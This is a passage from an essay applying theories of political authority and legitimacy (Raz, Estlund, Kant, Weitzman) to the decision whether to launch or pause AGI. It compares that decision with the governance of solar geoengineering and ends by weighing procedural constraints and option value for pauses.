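Joseph Raz gave the most influential version of the instrumental view. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He answers that authorities should serve the people they direct, a view he calls the service conception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes his main test, the normal justification thesis. Under this test, a person has authority over someone who would better follow the reasons she already has by obeying that person than by trying to follow them herself.

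Taxes illustrate the idea. A citizen already has reason to pay a fair share towards hospitals and roads, but she can't easily work out her share or make sure that others pay theirs. If she follows a competent tax authority, she will probably come closer to doing what she had reason to do anyway. The authority's ruling replaces her own calculation, because she would lose the benefit if she recalculated every year and paid whatever she thought best. Raz thinks the ability to coordinate people is a major source of political authority, and perhaps the main one.

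Raz's test can support a ban on AGI. Developers presumably already have reason not to kill everyone, and the unilateralist's curse suggests that most of those confident enough to launch would act on that reason better by obeying a sensible ban. But on Raz's account, a law has authority only over people who would do better by obeying it, and only on the matters where they would. A developer whose judgement was better than the legislature's might therefore have no duty to comply. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, notes that most theorists think every existing state has such "authority gaps", where its laws don't bind some of the people it claims to bind. He suggests that a law's democratic origin may close some of them.

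Every confident developer will think it is in one of the gaps. Raz's theory partly remedies this with what Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, calls the knowability condition, under which people are justified in following an authority only if they can form reliable beliefs about whether it is legitimate. So a laboratory can't ask the public to defer to its estimate of the risk when nobody outside can check that estimate, even if it is right. A regulator with no record of judging AGI launches has a similar difficulty, though it can at least publish its evidence. Raz's test is also about who may direct other people. Launching an AGI directs nobody, so passing the test wouldn't give a laboratory permission to put people at risk.

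Critics have found cases where the test seems to give the wrong answer. Stephen Darwall describes a financial adviser whose client would do better by following her every instruction. The client would be foolish to ignore her but has no duty to obey her. Raz could answer that people are free not to pursue financial gain, so the adviser is only making recommendations.

Thomas Christiano offers a harder case, in which the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he knows he will do the job badly and slow production. Doing what the Nazis tell him is the best way for George to act on his own reasons, so Raz's test implies that they have authority over him, which seems perverse. Nathan Adams proposes also requiring an authority to be trustworthy and to accept responsibility for its power to direct people. Rondel (2012) argues more generally in *Raz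 on Authority and Democracy* that the soundness of democratic decisions can't fully explain why people should respect them.

An instrumentalist can accept Adams's conditions and still hold that authority exists to serve people. But those conditions require a developer to be trustworthy, responsible and open to checking, which is much more than the licence requires, since under the licence a developer need only be sure of itself.

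### Who would get a vote

No institution lets the whole world vote on AGI. More than 133,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's statement calling for international action on superintelligence, according to Rost, but that is about one person in 60,000, and the signatories are self-selected. Governments can negotiate for their citizens, though some have never won a free election and others neglect their minorities. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's roughly ten thousand people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion. A treaty therefore has a weaker claim to represent the people it binds than a law in a well-run democracy, but a much stronger claim than a laboratory's board, which represents its shareholders at most.

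Many political theorists have defended the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The principle is difficult to apply because who is affected depends on what is decided. Suppose a region may build an airport in the north or in the south. The noise will affect people near whichever site it chooses, but the organizers have to settle who can vote before the choice is made. They could give a vote to everyone whom any option might affect, but then whoever draws up the options also determines the electorate. Adding a site near the border would give votes to people in the next country, and a decision to build nothing would affect travellers from anywhere.

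Deciding who should have a say is easier than usual for the general question of whether to build AGI, since both answers affect everyone alive. It is harder for narrower questions, such as whether a laboratory may start a particular training run. A run that produces an ordinary chatbot mainly concerns the company and its customers, while one that produces an AGI concerns the whole world, and nobody knows which it will be until the run is over. Giving eight billion people a say in every run would be absurd, so somebody has to decide which runs are dangerous enough to warrant it, and the laboratory shouldn't be the only one deciding.

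The principle also leaves open how much say each person should have. In an earlier example, an old man with 10 years left to live stood to gain from a risky launch, while a young woman with 55 years left stood to lose. Giving them equal votes respects them equally, but one could argue that she should have more votes because she has more to lose, or that he should because he can't wait for the next ballot.

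Another approach is to let neighbours decide together. *The Principle of Proximity* (Waldron, 2011) argues that people who live "unavoidably side by side", in Kant's phrase, most need a common state because they have the most frequent and varied conflicts. *Proximity Principle Adieu* lists what usually follows from living close together: people interact more often, over a wider range of matters, more deeply and more certainly. The farmer in Malawi and the laboratory in California hardly interact at all, yet the laboratory might kill her, so distance is no longer a good guide to who can affect whom. *Putting proximity in its place* (2020) argues that nearness can't tell us how to divide the world into separate peoples, because it is a matter of degree. But people don't have to make every decision in the same group. They can leave bus routes to the town and still need a common decision about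 AGI.

Future people can't vote, and the decision may determine whether they ever exist. If only those who will exist have a right to be considered, a launch that kills everyone leaves no future people to object, so the worst outcome looks like the one with the fewest objections. We should presumably count the people who might have lived, although nobody can say how many there would be or how they would vote.

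Ripstein's discussion of property suggests a more modest rule. An agreement among our ancestors to divide up the land couldn't by itself bind us, because they had no authority over people who weren't party to it. Similarly, the present generation can't settle the question of AGI for its descendants just by agreeing among itself. A later generation could repeal a ban but couldn't undo extinction, so a ban leaves it more of the decision. This reasoning doesn't help people who are dying now, for whom a twenty-year ban is final.

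Even a perfect electorate might be too slow, because nobody can organize a world vote if a reckless rival will launch an AGI in two weeks. City councils deal with this problem by deciding in advance on what grounds a fire chief may demolish a house to stop a fire from spreading. People could likewise authorize an inspector to cut the power to a data centre in an emergency, but somebody would have to create the office beforehand.

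### When there is no common institution yet

Kant held that individuals must live under a common legislature, executive and court, but he concluded only that nations should bring their disputes before a court. This would be a great improvement for most quarrels between states. For AGI, the court would also need inspectors to learn of a launch in time to rule on it.

Estlund's theory explains how a new institution could have authority over people who never joined it. He imagines that, before any system of public criminal justice exists, some people devise something like a modern jury trial, with evidence and cross-examination, and everyone can see that it is reasonably good at telling the guilty from the innocent. He thinks it would be wrong to refuse to accept the system's authority, and that it therefore has the same authority over those who refuse as it would if they had agreed. He calls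 this normative consent. By the same reasoning, if several governments set up an open and competent panel to examine AGI launches, a laboratory might have a duty to obey it even if it had declined to join.

This idea is easy to abuse, because every founder believes that reasonable people ought to accept their institution. In an example from the legal scholar Lea Brilmayer, the chairman of a board proposes a meeting and asks for objections, and silence counts as agreement. If a window washer comes in through the window and makes the same proposal, silence means nothing, because he has no standing to ask. A laboratory that publishes its launch plans and invites public comment is in the window washer's position, so it would be wrong to count the eight billion people who don't reply as having agreed.

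The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that where no authority exists, anyone may propose creating one. So a laboratory or a government may suggest a panel and ask others to join, but it may not treat its suggestion as permission to go ahead in the meantime.

A powerful state's right to go further and force others to join is more doubtful. A. John Simmons imagines a state that annexes its neighbour and then governs it justly. Most people feel that the annexed population still has a complaint. Those who think good government is enough reply that the violence and injustice of real annexations may be influencing our reaction. But some of the complaint probably remains even without that violence and injustice. Anna Stilz explains it by people's interest in living under institutions that reflect their own judgements and priorities. A superpower that compelled every other country to submit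 to its review panel would face the same complaint, even if the panel were fair.

One test of a panel's legitimacy is whether it can rule against its founder. If the United States created a panel that could stop Chinese laboratories but not American ones, it would only be imposing its own will through a formal procedure. If the panel could also stop a launch that the American president wanted, and China had an equal say in choosing its members, other countries would have a reason to regard it as theirs too. Pettit's demand for shared control and Kant's demand for a common judge both support the second kind of panel.

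An actor that accepts the duty to decide together must also avoid making a common decision impossible, as it would by launching an AGI that kills everyone or leaves a single company in control of the world. A temporary halt leaves the question open for most people, which counts in its favour even before anyone agrees about the risk. But no developer can create a common procedure alone. If its rivals reject every treaty and panel, under Kant's argument a developer still may not treat its own will as law for everyone else, and the argument doesn't specify when it may stop seeking a common procedure.

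## Solar geoengineering as a parallel case

Solar geoengineering raises a similar problem. A powerful country could probably cool the whole planet without asking anyone else, and this might ruin harvests abroad. If no country does so, heatwaves will go on killing people who did little to cause global warming and never agreed to it. As with AGI, no option has everyone's consent. Unlike with AGI, people have already attempted geoengineering on a small scale, and others have told them what they should have done first.

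### How it would work

*Solar Geoengineering Landscape Analysis* (Horton, 2024) identifies stratospheric aerosol injection as the leading proposal for cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Aircraft would carry a sulphur compound, most likely sulphur dioxide, about 18 to 20 kilometres up, higher than airliners fly. The gas would turn into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, and winds would spread them around the globe. Rain washes such droplets out of the lower atmosphere within days, but in the stratosphere they last for a year or more. They would need to block only about 1% of incoming sunlight.

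We know from volcanoes that solar geoengineering works quickly. Weitzman (2015) recounts in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* that after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the Earth's surface cooled by about 0.5°C for a year or two and then warmed again. Cutting emissions works far more slowly. Even if everyone stopped emitting carbon dioxide at once, about 70% of the rise in its concentration would remain a century later, according to a rule of thumb Weitzman takes from climate scientists.

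The droplets would not remove carbon dioxide, which would keep making the sea more acidic. They might also damage the ozone layer. Some regions would cool more than others, so the philosopher Clark (2023) warns that the method doesn't promise to restore a world without climate change. According to SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* (Horton, 2024), climate models consistently show that if a country sprays in only one hemisphere, the tropical rain belt moves away from the cooled hemisphere. A northern country that cooled only the north could cause drought in West Africa.

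Stopping suddenly would be dangerous too. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) describes this "termination shock" as the worst case. Suppose spraying has offset 1°C of warming for decades, and then a war grounds the planes. The droplets would fall out of the air within a year or two, and most of the offset warming might return within ten years. That would be more than four times as fast as the planet is warming now. The shock would be smaller if the spraying had offset less warming, and a country could avoid most of the shock by phasing out the spraying over several decades.

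Stratospheric aerosol injection would be cheap. *The cost of stratospheric aerosol injection through 2100* (Smith, 2020) estimates about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided, or a little over $2 for each person on Earth. A newer design for an unmanned plane may allow faster deployment. SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought* (2026) reports that each plane would lift 7.5 tons twice a day for 250 days a year, so 267 planes could deliver a million tons a year. The planes would cost about $1.1 billion to develop, $5.3 billion to buy and $930 million a year to fly. These figures leave out the airbases and the sulphur, and cooling the planet by 1°C would take more than ten times as much material.

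### The same argument about the weather

Suppose a hot country loses 100,000 people in a heatwave and decides to start spraying. Its neighbour relies on the monsoon and fears that spraying will make it fail. The hot country says that not spraying imposes deaths on people who never agreed to them, and its neighbour says the same about spraying. Someone who accepted the six steps would tell both governments to compare expected harms, and each would then act on its own estimate.

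The harm of inaction falls mainly on poor, hot countries. Andy Parker runs the Degrees Initiative, a British charity that funds research in such countries, including a project in Bangladesh. In *This technology could alter the entire planet*, he says these countries have "the most to gain" if solar geoengineering works.

The hot country's complaint is in one respect stronger than the complaint of a patient waiting for an AGI to cure her. Rich countries caused much of the warming, whereas a government that bans AGI didn't cause her cancer. If a rich country forbids a hot country to cool itself, it blocks relief from a harm it helped cause, which is hard to describe as merely failing to help. So if harmful inaction were enough to override demands for a fair procedure, we would expect those demands to be weak here.

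### The free driver

Economists usually describe climate change as a free-rider problem. Cutting emissions is expensive and every country shares the benefit, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Weitzman argues that solar geoengineering has the opposite problem. It is so cheap that any country able to do it can choose the level it likes best. Countries that want less cooling can't easily warm the planet back up, so the country that wants the most sets the level for everyone. He calls that country the free driver. Unlike the actor who goes first under the unilateralist's curse, the free driver need not have made a mistake, and may knowingly choose a level that suits it but leaves other countries worse off.

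In Weitzman's model, a citizen of country *i* prefers a level of cooling *x*ᵢ. If the actual level *y* is higher, the citizen suffers a loss of λ(*y* − *x*ᵢ), and if it is lower, a loss of (1 − λ)(*x*ᵢ − *y*). λ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how bad too much cooling is relative to too little. Weitzman suggests 3/4, which makes a unit of excess cooling three times as bad as a unit too little.

He then proposes a world assembly in which each country's votes are proportional to its population. Raising the level of cooling takes at least three-quarters of the votes, but lowering it takes only a quarter. He proves that the level no such vote can change also has the smallest total loss.

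Suppose five countries with equal populations want 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 3 units of cooling. Without any rule, the last country sets the level at 3 for everyone. In the assembly, four of the five prefer 0.5 to nothing, so a proposal to start at 0.5 passes with 80% of the votes. Only three countries want to go on to 1, so the level stays at 0.5. The country that wants no cooling can't bring it back down, because it has 20% of the votes and needs 25%.

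The table adds up the losses of one citizen from each country. The middle column uses Weitzman's weights, and the last column reverses them.

| Level of cooling | Loss if too much is three times as bad | Loss if too little is three times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody sprays) | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.5 (Weitzman's rule) | 1.38 | 3.13 |
| 1.5 | 2.63 | 1.88 |
| 3 (the free driver decides) | 6.75 | 2.25 |

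With Weitzman's weights, the free driver does more than four times as much damage as inaction. If the weights are reversed, which Weitzman admits could be right in some scenarios, it does half as much damage as inaction, and the best level rises to 1.5. A country with lethal heatwaves and its neighbour with the monsoon will presumably disagree about whether to reverse them. Weitzman would therefore like countries to agree on λ at a constitutional convention, well before anyone is ready to spray and before they know whether the rule will work for or against them.

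He says his proposal is "almost surely" naive, because there are few precedents for international votes that bind the losers. He also assumes that everybody has the same λ, although the two countries in the example plainly have different ones.

Still, the derivation is awkward for a defender of step 5, the reduction to expected harm. Weitzman starts by adding up everyone's losses, much as step 5 recommends, and ends up recommending a vote. A government can't minimise the world's losses without knowing what people elsewhere want, and asking them is the obvious way to find out.

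The rule would need changes for AGI. People who disagree about AGI mostly disagree about facts, such as the probability of extinction, and a majority can be wrong about those. A launch also either happens or doesn't, so voters couldn't settle on 0.5. They could require three-quarters of the votes to permit a launch and a quarter to block one, but somebody would still have to choose the fractions.

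### Would a country really act alone?

Joshua Horton, who studies the politics of geoengineering, has doubted the free-driver story for fifteen years. *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism* (Horton 2011) calls fear of lone action "largely misplaced". In a later SRM360 article, he argues that the benefits of cooling would be uncertain, take years to appear, and go to the whole world, while sanctions, and possibly missile strikes, would immediately hit the country that did the spraying. He therefore expects a rational government to look for partners rather than act alone.

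Few countries could attempt solar geoengineering. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) count about ten states with the aerospace industry to build the planes needed to cool the planet by 1°C by 2050, a pace they don't consider sensible. Only two, the United States and China, could continue against strong opposition. A secret programme seems impossible because it would need so many flights. In *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection Tactics and Costs in the First 15 Years*, Smith and Wagner (2018) estimate about 4,000 in the first year, with the annual number rising by 4,000 each year after that.

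Opponents might also find a way to cancel the cooling. Parker, Horton and Keith (2018), in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, consider a country that releases a warming gas, or a substance that makes the sprayed droplets clump together and fall. Suppose state A wants to spray and state B would rather cancel the effect than live with it, but both would prefer no intervention to paying for two programmes that undo each other. If A believes B's threat, it won't start. B then has a veto, but only if its method is cheap, fairly harmless and short-lived. Sulphur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas that stays in the air for over 3,000 years, would be more like a doomsday device. If A doesn't believe the threat, the two may end up in a dangerous standoff.

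Möller and Young, however, in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, think researchers should pay more attention to aggressive states. A government might want the technology for military or commercial advantage, as *It's Not the Climate, Stupid* suggests. Horton's comparison of costs and benefits would then leave out that government's main motive. Reynolds and Wagner, in *Highly decentralized solar geoengineering*, imagine thousands of activists using small balloons, perhaps with a government's quiet support. Existing aircraft could spray near the poles, where less altitude is needed, so more than ten states might be capable of it. More than half of the climate researchers in a New Scientist poll, described in a HeraldNet column, expected a "rogue actor" to be behind any large-scale attempt.

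Horton is probably right that a small country couldn't keep up a large programme for long against the will of the great powers. But his argument is about who would be strong enough to resist, and on that basis Bangladesh has no say unless a superpower takes its side. Horton and his colleagues recognise this and want poorer countries to have real representation.

His reassurance also depends on time. Cooling takes years of visible flights, so other governments can protest, threaten and bargain while it is under way. A developer could launch an AGI before foreign governments knew it existed, and they couldn't count on having a countermeasure like the substance that would make cooling particles clump together and fall.

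### What the ethicists ask for

Guidelines for geoengineering research often require consent, and critics reject some methods for lack of it, but Wong observes in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that hardly anyone says what kind of consent they mean. In 2009, David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer gave one of the clearer answers, drawing on the ethics of medical trials. They wanted researchers to obtain the public's consent through its governments, which avoids giving everyone a veto. They also wanted researchers to show that the likely benefits justify the risks and that both are fairly shared, and to keep each experiment as small as the science allows.

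Patrick Taylor Smith applies the republican ideal of non-domination to research itself. Research is how a state would gain the power to dim the sun at will, and having that power would count as domination even if the state never used it. *The Dark Sun Network* also proposes governance that respects non-domination, built from the bottom up and starting from American environmental law. Daniel Callies asks instead what would make a governing institution legitimate, and his criteria include accountability and transparency. An institution could meet these criteria without unanimous consent, but a laboratory or government acting alone could not meet them if it kept its reasons secret.

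The strongest objection to this caution is that banning research wrongs the people most exposed to heat. Suppose that rich countries ban all research, and that thirty years later one of them starts spraying in an emergency. Bangladesh would have to live with the effects without having studied what spraying does to floods or disease. If the method were useless, research would have shown that too, and people could have stopped hoping for it.

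Critics answer that research gathers momentum. The climate scientist Katharine Ricke, quoted in Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), thinks people have good reason to be anxious about what small experiments "will lead to next and next and next". *Toward Dangerous US Unilateralism on Solar Geoengineering* argues that scientists won't decide whether to deploy the method, so a country should arrange international governance and public participation before paying them to develop it. Hulme (2026), in *Injecting particulates into the atmosphere isn’t a magical fix*, doubts there is much to gain, because lowering global temperatures does little to reduce most of the risks that matter to people.

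Hulme may be wrong, but his doubt matters only for estimating how much harm a delay would do. Ricke's worry applies more to some experiments than to others. Running a computer model in Dhaka does not give anyone a fleet of aircraft, but a company that has built such a fleet has a reason to want it used.

### When people tried

In July 2012 a company released about 100 tonnes of an iron compound into the Pacific off Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in western Canada. This was ocean fertilisation, not solar geoengineering. The iron was meant to feed plankton, which would feed salmon and absorb carbon dioxide, for which the company could sell credits. The Haida village of Old Massett had voted to pay for it, but the ocean there doesn't belong to one village, and the release caused international protests. Parties to two treaties, one on dumping at sea and one on biodiversity, had already adopted moratoria,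 which Horton's 2011 paper discusses. The moratoria didn't prevent the release, but they gave critics a standard to appeal to.

Harvard scientists were far more careful but made less progress. Their experiment, SCoPEx, would have released a kilogram or two of mineral dust from a balloon to see how it behaved. They planned a first flight over northern Sweden in 2021 to test the equipment without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected that nobody had consulted them, and the project's own advisory committee recommended a halt. Harvard gave up the experiment in 2024. The Verge's *A controversial experiment to artificially cool Earth was canceled* blamed the cancellation on the failure to consult communities. In Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), one expert said that scientists had still carried out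 no field experiments on the method in the stratosphere.

Luke Iseman's start-up, Make Sunsets, began launching balloons in April 2022 without waiting for an advisory committee, according to Miller in *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. The first flights were in Mexico, and in January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit such experiments. It complained that the company had given no notice and had not sought consent from the government or local communities. The balloons carried far too little sulphur to change the climate, so Mexico's objection can hardly have been about damage. The company moved to the United States, where it sold "Cooling Credits" and was still launching balloons in mid-2025.

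Stardust, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, is more ambitious. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) reports that it has raised $75 million to develop its own reflective particles and aircraft to disperse them. The company hopes to sell the system to governments, and says it will leave the decision to deploy to them and won't deploy anything itself. As of January, it hadn't revealed exactly what its particles were made of, according to Infostart's *Klímavédelem* (2026). In March, IO+ reported that the first outdoor experiments might take place as early as April. Douglas MacMartin, a researcher at Cornell University, thinks the company is moving much too fast. The biodiversity moratorium covers large-scale deployment but doesn't clearly forbid small commercial tests, so Stardust can run them without clearly violating it.

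The British government's research agency ARIA took a more open approach. In 2025 it announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments, and promised to publish environmental assessments and consult local people before any outdoor experiment began. It also funds work on governing the technology, including part of Young's research on conflict.

Some critics think no procedure would be good enough. Since 2022, hundreds of researchers have signed a call for an international non-use agreement, under which governments would not deploy solar geoengineering or fund its development. The field has kept growing anyway. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents attended a three-day meeting on climate intervention in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), and they remained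 deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. The meeting was closed to the public, which won't have reassured people who already suspected that a small group was making plans to alter the weather.

### How far the comparison goes

A government could start solar geoengineering on a small scale and stop if the results were bad, though the early stages might reveal little about a larger programme. Releasing a million tons of material a year might cool the planet by about 0.1°C, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between years. But people would usually survive an error and could correct it. A developer can also release an AI system in stages, but if the system turns out at one stage to be able to kill everyone, nobody may be left to correct the error.

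Competition is also weaker, because the first country to cool the planet can't keep the benefit to itself, and no company earns a large profit by spraying a month before its rivals. That may be changing. In *Planetary Power*, Lazard (2026) sees states and companies seeking a strategic advantage while governance lags behind. An American report, summarised in *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (March'2026)* (2026), warns that China might get ahead. AI developers have long given the same reason for hurrying.

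Despite these differences, the complaints about geoengineering resemble those about AGI. People wanted notice before a release, consultation if they lived nearby, and to know what the particles contained. They wanted someone other than the sponsor to check the plans, and they didn't want one company or country to control the planet's temperature. Hardly anyone demanded the individual consent of eight billion people. They made these demands knowing global warming was killing people in the meantime.

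This could simply mean that the demands are popular. People who would oppose geoengineering under any procedure have a good reason to ask for a slow one. The critics who write letters and attend meetings are also not representative of people in general, and a farmer whose crops are failing may care less than they do about environmental assessments.

The range of people making the demands is somewhat better evidence. Talati (2026), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, wants inclusive and accountable oversight of research rather than an end to it. ARIA funds experiments and still promises to consult. Even Stardust says that governments should decide. When people who want opposite outcomes accept some of the same procedures, those procedures come closer to passing Estlund's test, under which a claim to authority must be acceptable to every qualified point of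 view. The demands also have fairly good reasons behind them. The people who would lose rainfall are mostly not the ones who would fly the planes, and outsiders can't judge the danger of a particle whose ingredients are secret.

But these demands have required little sacrifice so far. Nobody has yet had a proven method of solar geoengineering ready to deploy while a heatwave killed a million people and a committee asked for another six months. Some of today's critics might then support deploying it without waiting. A developer who says that people die because of every month without AGI claims to be in that position already, and the history of solar geoengineering contains no case in which people kept to a procedure when the delay meant so many deaths.

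## Which procedural constraints survive

We couldn't use unanimous consent to rank the options because no option had it. A procedural constraint fails in the same way if everything an actor could do would violate it. So for each constraint, we can ask whether a developer could race without violating it, and whether a government could stop that developer without violating it. We can also ask whether the constraint is worth following when people die during the delay.

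Seven constraints recur in the arguments so far. They require an actor to publish its decision and reasons, let independent people check its estimate of the risk, give notice and hear objections, avoid deception and force, prefer options that leave the decision open, compensate losers or share the gains, and answer for the act afterwards.

### Reasons, checks and hearings

An actor publishes its reasons by saying in advance what it will do and why, including its value of *p*, its baseline and its evidence, which takes little time. Publication improves outcomes because outsiders can spot errors, and it matters for authority because nobody can contest a decision they don't know about. A government can publish its case for a ban as easily as a developer can for a launch.

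An actor can't always be fully open, because a full account of how an AGI works might help a reckless rival build one, and announcing a raid would give the developer time to move its chips. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, who spent three years on safety teams at OpenAI before resigning, accepts that some secrecy is legitimate. But he doesn't want the fear of leaks to be "a trump card applicable in every circumstance", and he thinks an actor that cites it should be able to name a specific threat based on current intelligence. He also suggests consulting people about hypothetical cases in advance. For example, a government could ask this year when the public would want a launch or a raid, without revealing whether anyone was planning one. An actor can therefore often publish its reasons while keeping its methods secret.

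An independent check requires reviewers who gain nothing from the result. Saunders would not rely even on people who have worked hard to make a system safe, because he doubts that they can think critically about its dangers. He ranks mathematical proof as the best kind of evidence, though he thinks it is impossible for AI, and "vibes" as the worst. An argument that nobody independent has examined ranks just above vibes. He also wants harms and benefits assessed with equal rigour, so reviewers should examine the claim that stopping leads to 100 million deaths as carefully as they examine *p*. The main reason for requiring independent review is that it leads to better outcomes, as in the example of the 100 confident actors. The requirement applies equally to racing and stopping. Review takes time, and the reviewers have to see some secrets.

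Nobody can measure *p*, so a check on *p* itself only replaces the developer's guess with a reviewer's. But much of the case for acting consists of claims that reviewers can check, such as whether the system passed its tests, whether the engineers understood a failure or just patched it, and how close the rivals are. Saunders warns developers not to hurry to beat a competitor whose progress they have never looked into. He thinks the Manhattan Project scientists might have learned sooner that Germany was not close to a bomb.

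Notice and a hearing mainly affect the actor's authority to decide, as in the case of the defendant whom the judge never let speak. The actor has to tell people early enough for their objections to matter, and then answer those objections. Patients deserve a hearing before a ban as much as the public does before a launch. This can take months, and it may let an opponent move first. A hearing needs only a competent speaker for each main objection and someone who has to reply, so it is possible even though nobody can hear eight billion people.

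A worse problem is that the actor may already have made up its mind. A developer that listens to every objection and then launches has technically complied, but it has gained no authority over the people who objected. One reader of Saunders's essay raised a related worry that organisations under public pressure tend to produce public relations rather than the truth. Publication and hearings are therefore minimum requirements, and meeting them doesn't give an actor permission to go ahead.

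### Force, payment and blame

The rule against deception and force needs changing. A legal ban on launching AGI relies on the threat of punishment, so a strict version of the rule would stop police from enforcing the ban while still allowing a launch, which involves no such threat.

A better version forbids private force and allows public force under a law that people knew about beforehand. It is based on who has the authority to use force, but it also improves outcomes, because plans to use force frighten rivals into hurrying. An actor who follows it loses the advantage of surprise. Saunders is open to more than this, and thinks sabotage might be better than a dangerous race if some party is behaving recklessly. He mentions the wartime sabotage of heavy water production in Norway, and Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. He wouldn't condone sabotage today, and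 would only ever condone it by a government. But the saboteur would usually be the one judging who was reckless.

The rule against deception survives better, because neither racing nor stopping normally requires lies. Inspectors can arrive unannounced without lying about whether they inspect. The hard case is a lie that saves everyone, such as an official telling the night shift that the building is on fire to get them away from a lethal launch. Most people would forgive that lie, but an exception for emergencies hardly justifies a general policy of lying.

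One reason for compensation is fairness to each person, which is closer to authority than to total outcomes, although having to pay for harm also gives an actor a reason to be careful. Sharing the gains can serve the same purpose as compensation, for example if a successful developer gives its cures to countries that had no part in the work.

Suppose a developer had to pay for the risk in advance, at a made-up price of $1 million for each expected death. It would owe $8 trillion if *p* were 0.1%, and $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output, if *p* were 10%. Compensation is worth demanding for smaller losses, but no developer could afford to pay for a serious risk of extinction.

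Accountability after the act means that others can judge the actor and punish or remove it. This deters carelessness and gives people some control over those in power. It works reasonably well for a ban, because courts, voters and patients' families will still be there afterwards. It comes too late for a lethal launch, so a developer has to be held accountable for earlier steps, such as hiding a failed test.

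Saunders's example is the physicist Leo Szilard. He and Albert Einstein had some influence when they warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible. By 1945 Szilard was petitioning the government to tell Japan the terms for surrender before using the bomb, but the petition never reached President Truman. Saunders concludes that people shouldn't give power to anyone who can't be held to account.

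### Leaving the decision open

A landlord who thinks a wall is probably useless should still wait to knock it down if a surveyor is coming on Thursday. He can still knock it down later, but if he does it today and the wall was holding up the roof, he can't undo the damage.

Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to use information that arrives later. *Metis AI* (2026) recounts how Arrow and Fisher developed a version of the idea for environmental decisions in 1974, showing that when an act is irreversible and its results are uncertain, the ability to act differently later has a value that a one-off calculation of expected value leaves out. Dixit and Pindyck generalised this in 1994 by comparing an irreversible commitment to using up a financial option, so the case for committing has to be stronger than if one could change course.

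In the running example, suppose everyone agrees that *p* is 1%, so launching now looks better than never launching. The developer could also pause for five years, during which 10 million people would die whom AGI would have saved. After the pause, the developer launches unless research has shown that the system is lethal.

| Choice | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Never launch | 100 million |
| Pause, learn nothing, then launch | 90 million |
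| Launch now | 80 million |
| Pause, with an even chance of exposing a lethal system | 50 million |
| Pause, with certainty of exposing a lethal system | 11 million |

The last figure is an average over two cases. There is a 99% chance that the system is safe, in which case only the 10 million die, and a 1% chance that it is lethal, in which case nobody launches it and 100 million die. The average is 0.99 × 10 million + 0.01 × 100 million, or about 11 million.

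A pause in which nobody learns anything is worse than launching now, so all the benefit comes from learning. The research doesn't have to be very good, though, because the pause is worthwhile if the research has more than about a 13% chance of exposing a lethal system. The example also counts against a ban that nobody can lift, because 100 million people would die under it even if research later showed that AGI was safe.

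The confident managers can still justify launching now. They put *p* at 0.1%, so they expect 8 million deaths from launching now, fewer than the 10 million who would die during the pause. Even perfect research can't make the pause worthwhile unless *p* is above about 0.13%. That threshold is roughly a tenth of the earlier break-even point of 1.25%, so option value should change many other people's minds.

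The constraint therefore also needs to rest on authority. An actor that accepts the duty to decide with others can't risk leaving nobody to decide, and this reason to pause doesn't depend on the managers' estimate.

### What is wrong with pauses

For someone who dies in the third year of a pause, the pause is as final as extinction would have been. It is reversible only in that the survivors can change the policy. Supporters who call a pause "reversible" without mentioning the dead slightly understate its harm. They owe patients a pause no longer than the research needs, and perhaps early access to treatments from specialised AI.

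Nobody knows how much safety research would reduce the danger of advanced AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that caps the monthly risk of catastrophe and also sets a deadline for AI to reach each level of ability, so that no rival overtakes. In Gan's numerical scenario, safety research has to cut the danger of the final system by a factor of about 57 to keep the risk under the cap. This takes at least 17.2 months if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety, and the deadline allows 30. If the research is half as productive, it takes more than 34 months, and the regulator has to either exceed the cap or miss the deadline.

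Delay greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe if safety research is productive enough. In the scenario, a laboratory that does this research before building cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but loses 13% of the value of its services over five years. These figures depend on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. Gan also separates the danger of advancing to stronger systems, which a pause stops, from the danger of running existing ones, which it doesn't.

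A pause may also never end. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Whenever the launch date arrives, they say "not today". This could even be rational, because if those in charge are always neither old nor sick, each new group may personally gain from waiting a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but worries about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing. So a pause enforced by a treaty strong enough to stop everybody may also be the hardest kind to end.

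In the example, the danger of a permanent ban is a reason to design the pause carefully, but it doesn't settle whether to pause. If research has a 50% chance of exposing a lethal system, pausing is better than launching now unless the chance of a permanent ban is above about 60%. If research has only a 20% chance, that limit drops to about 23%.

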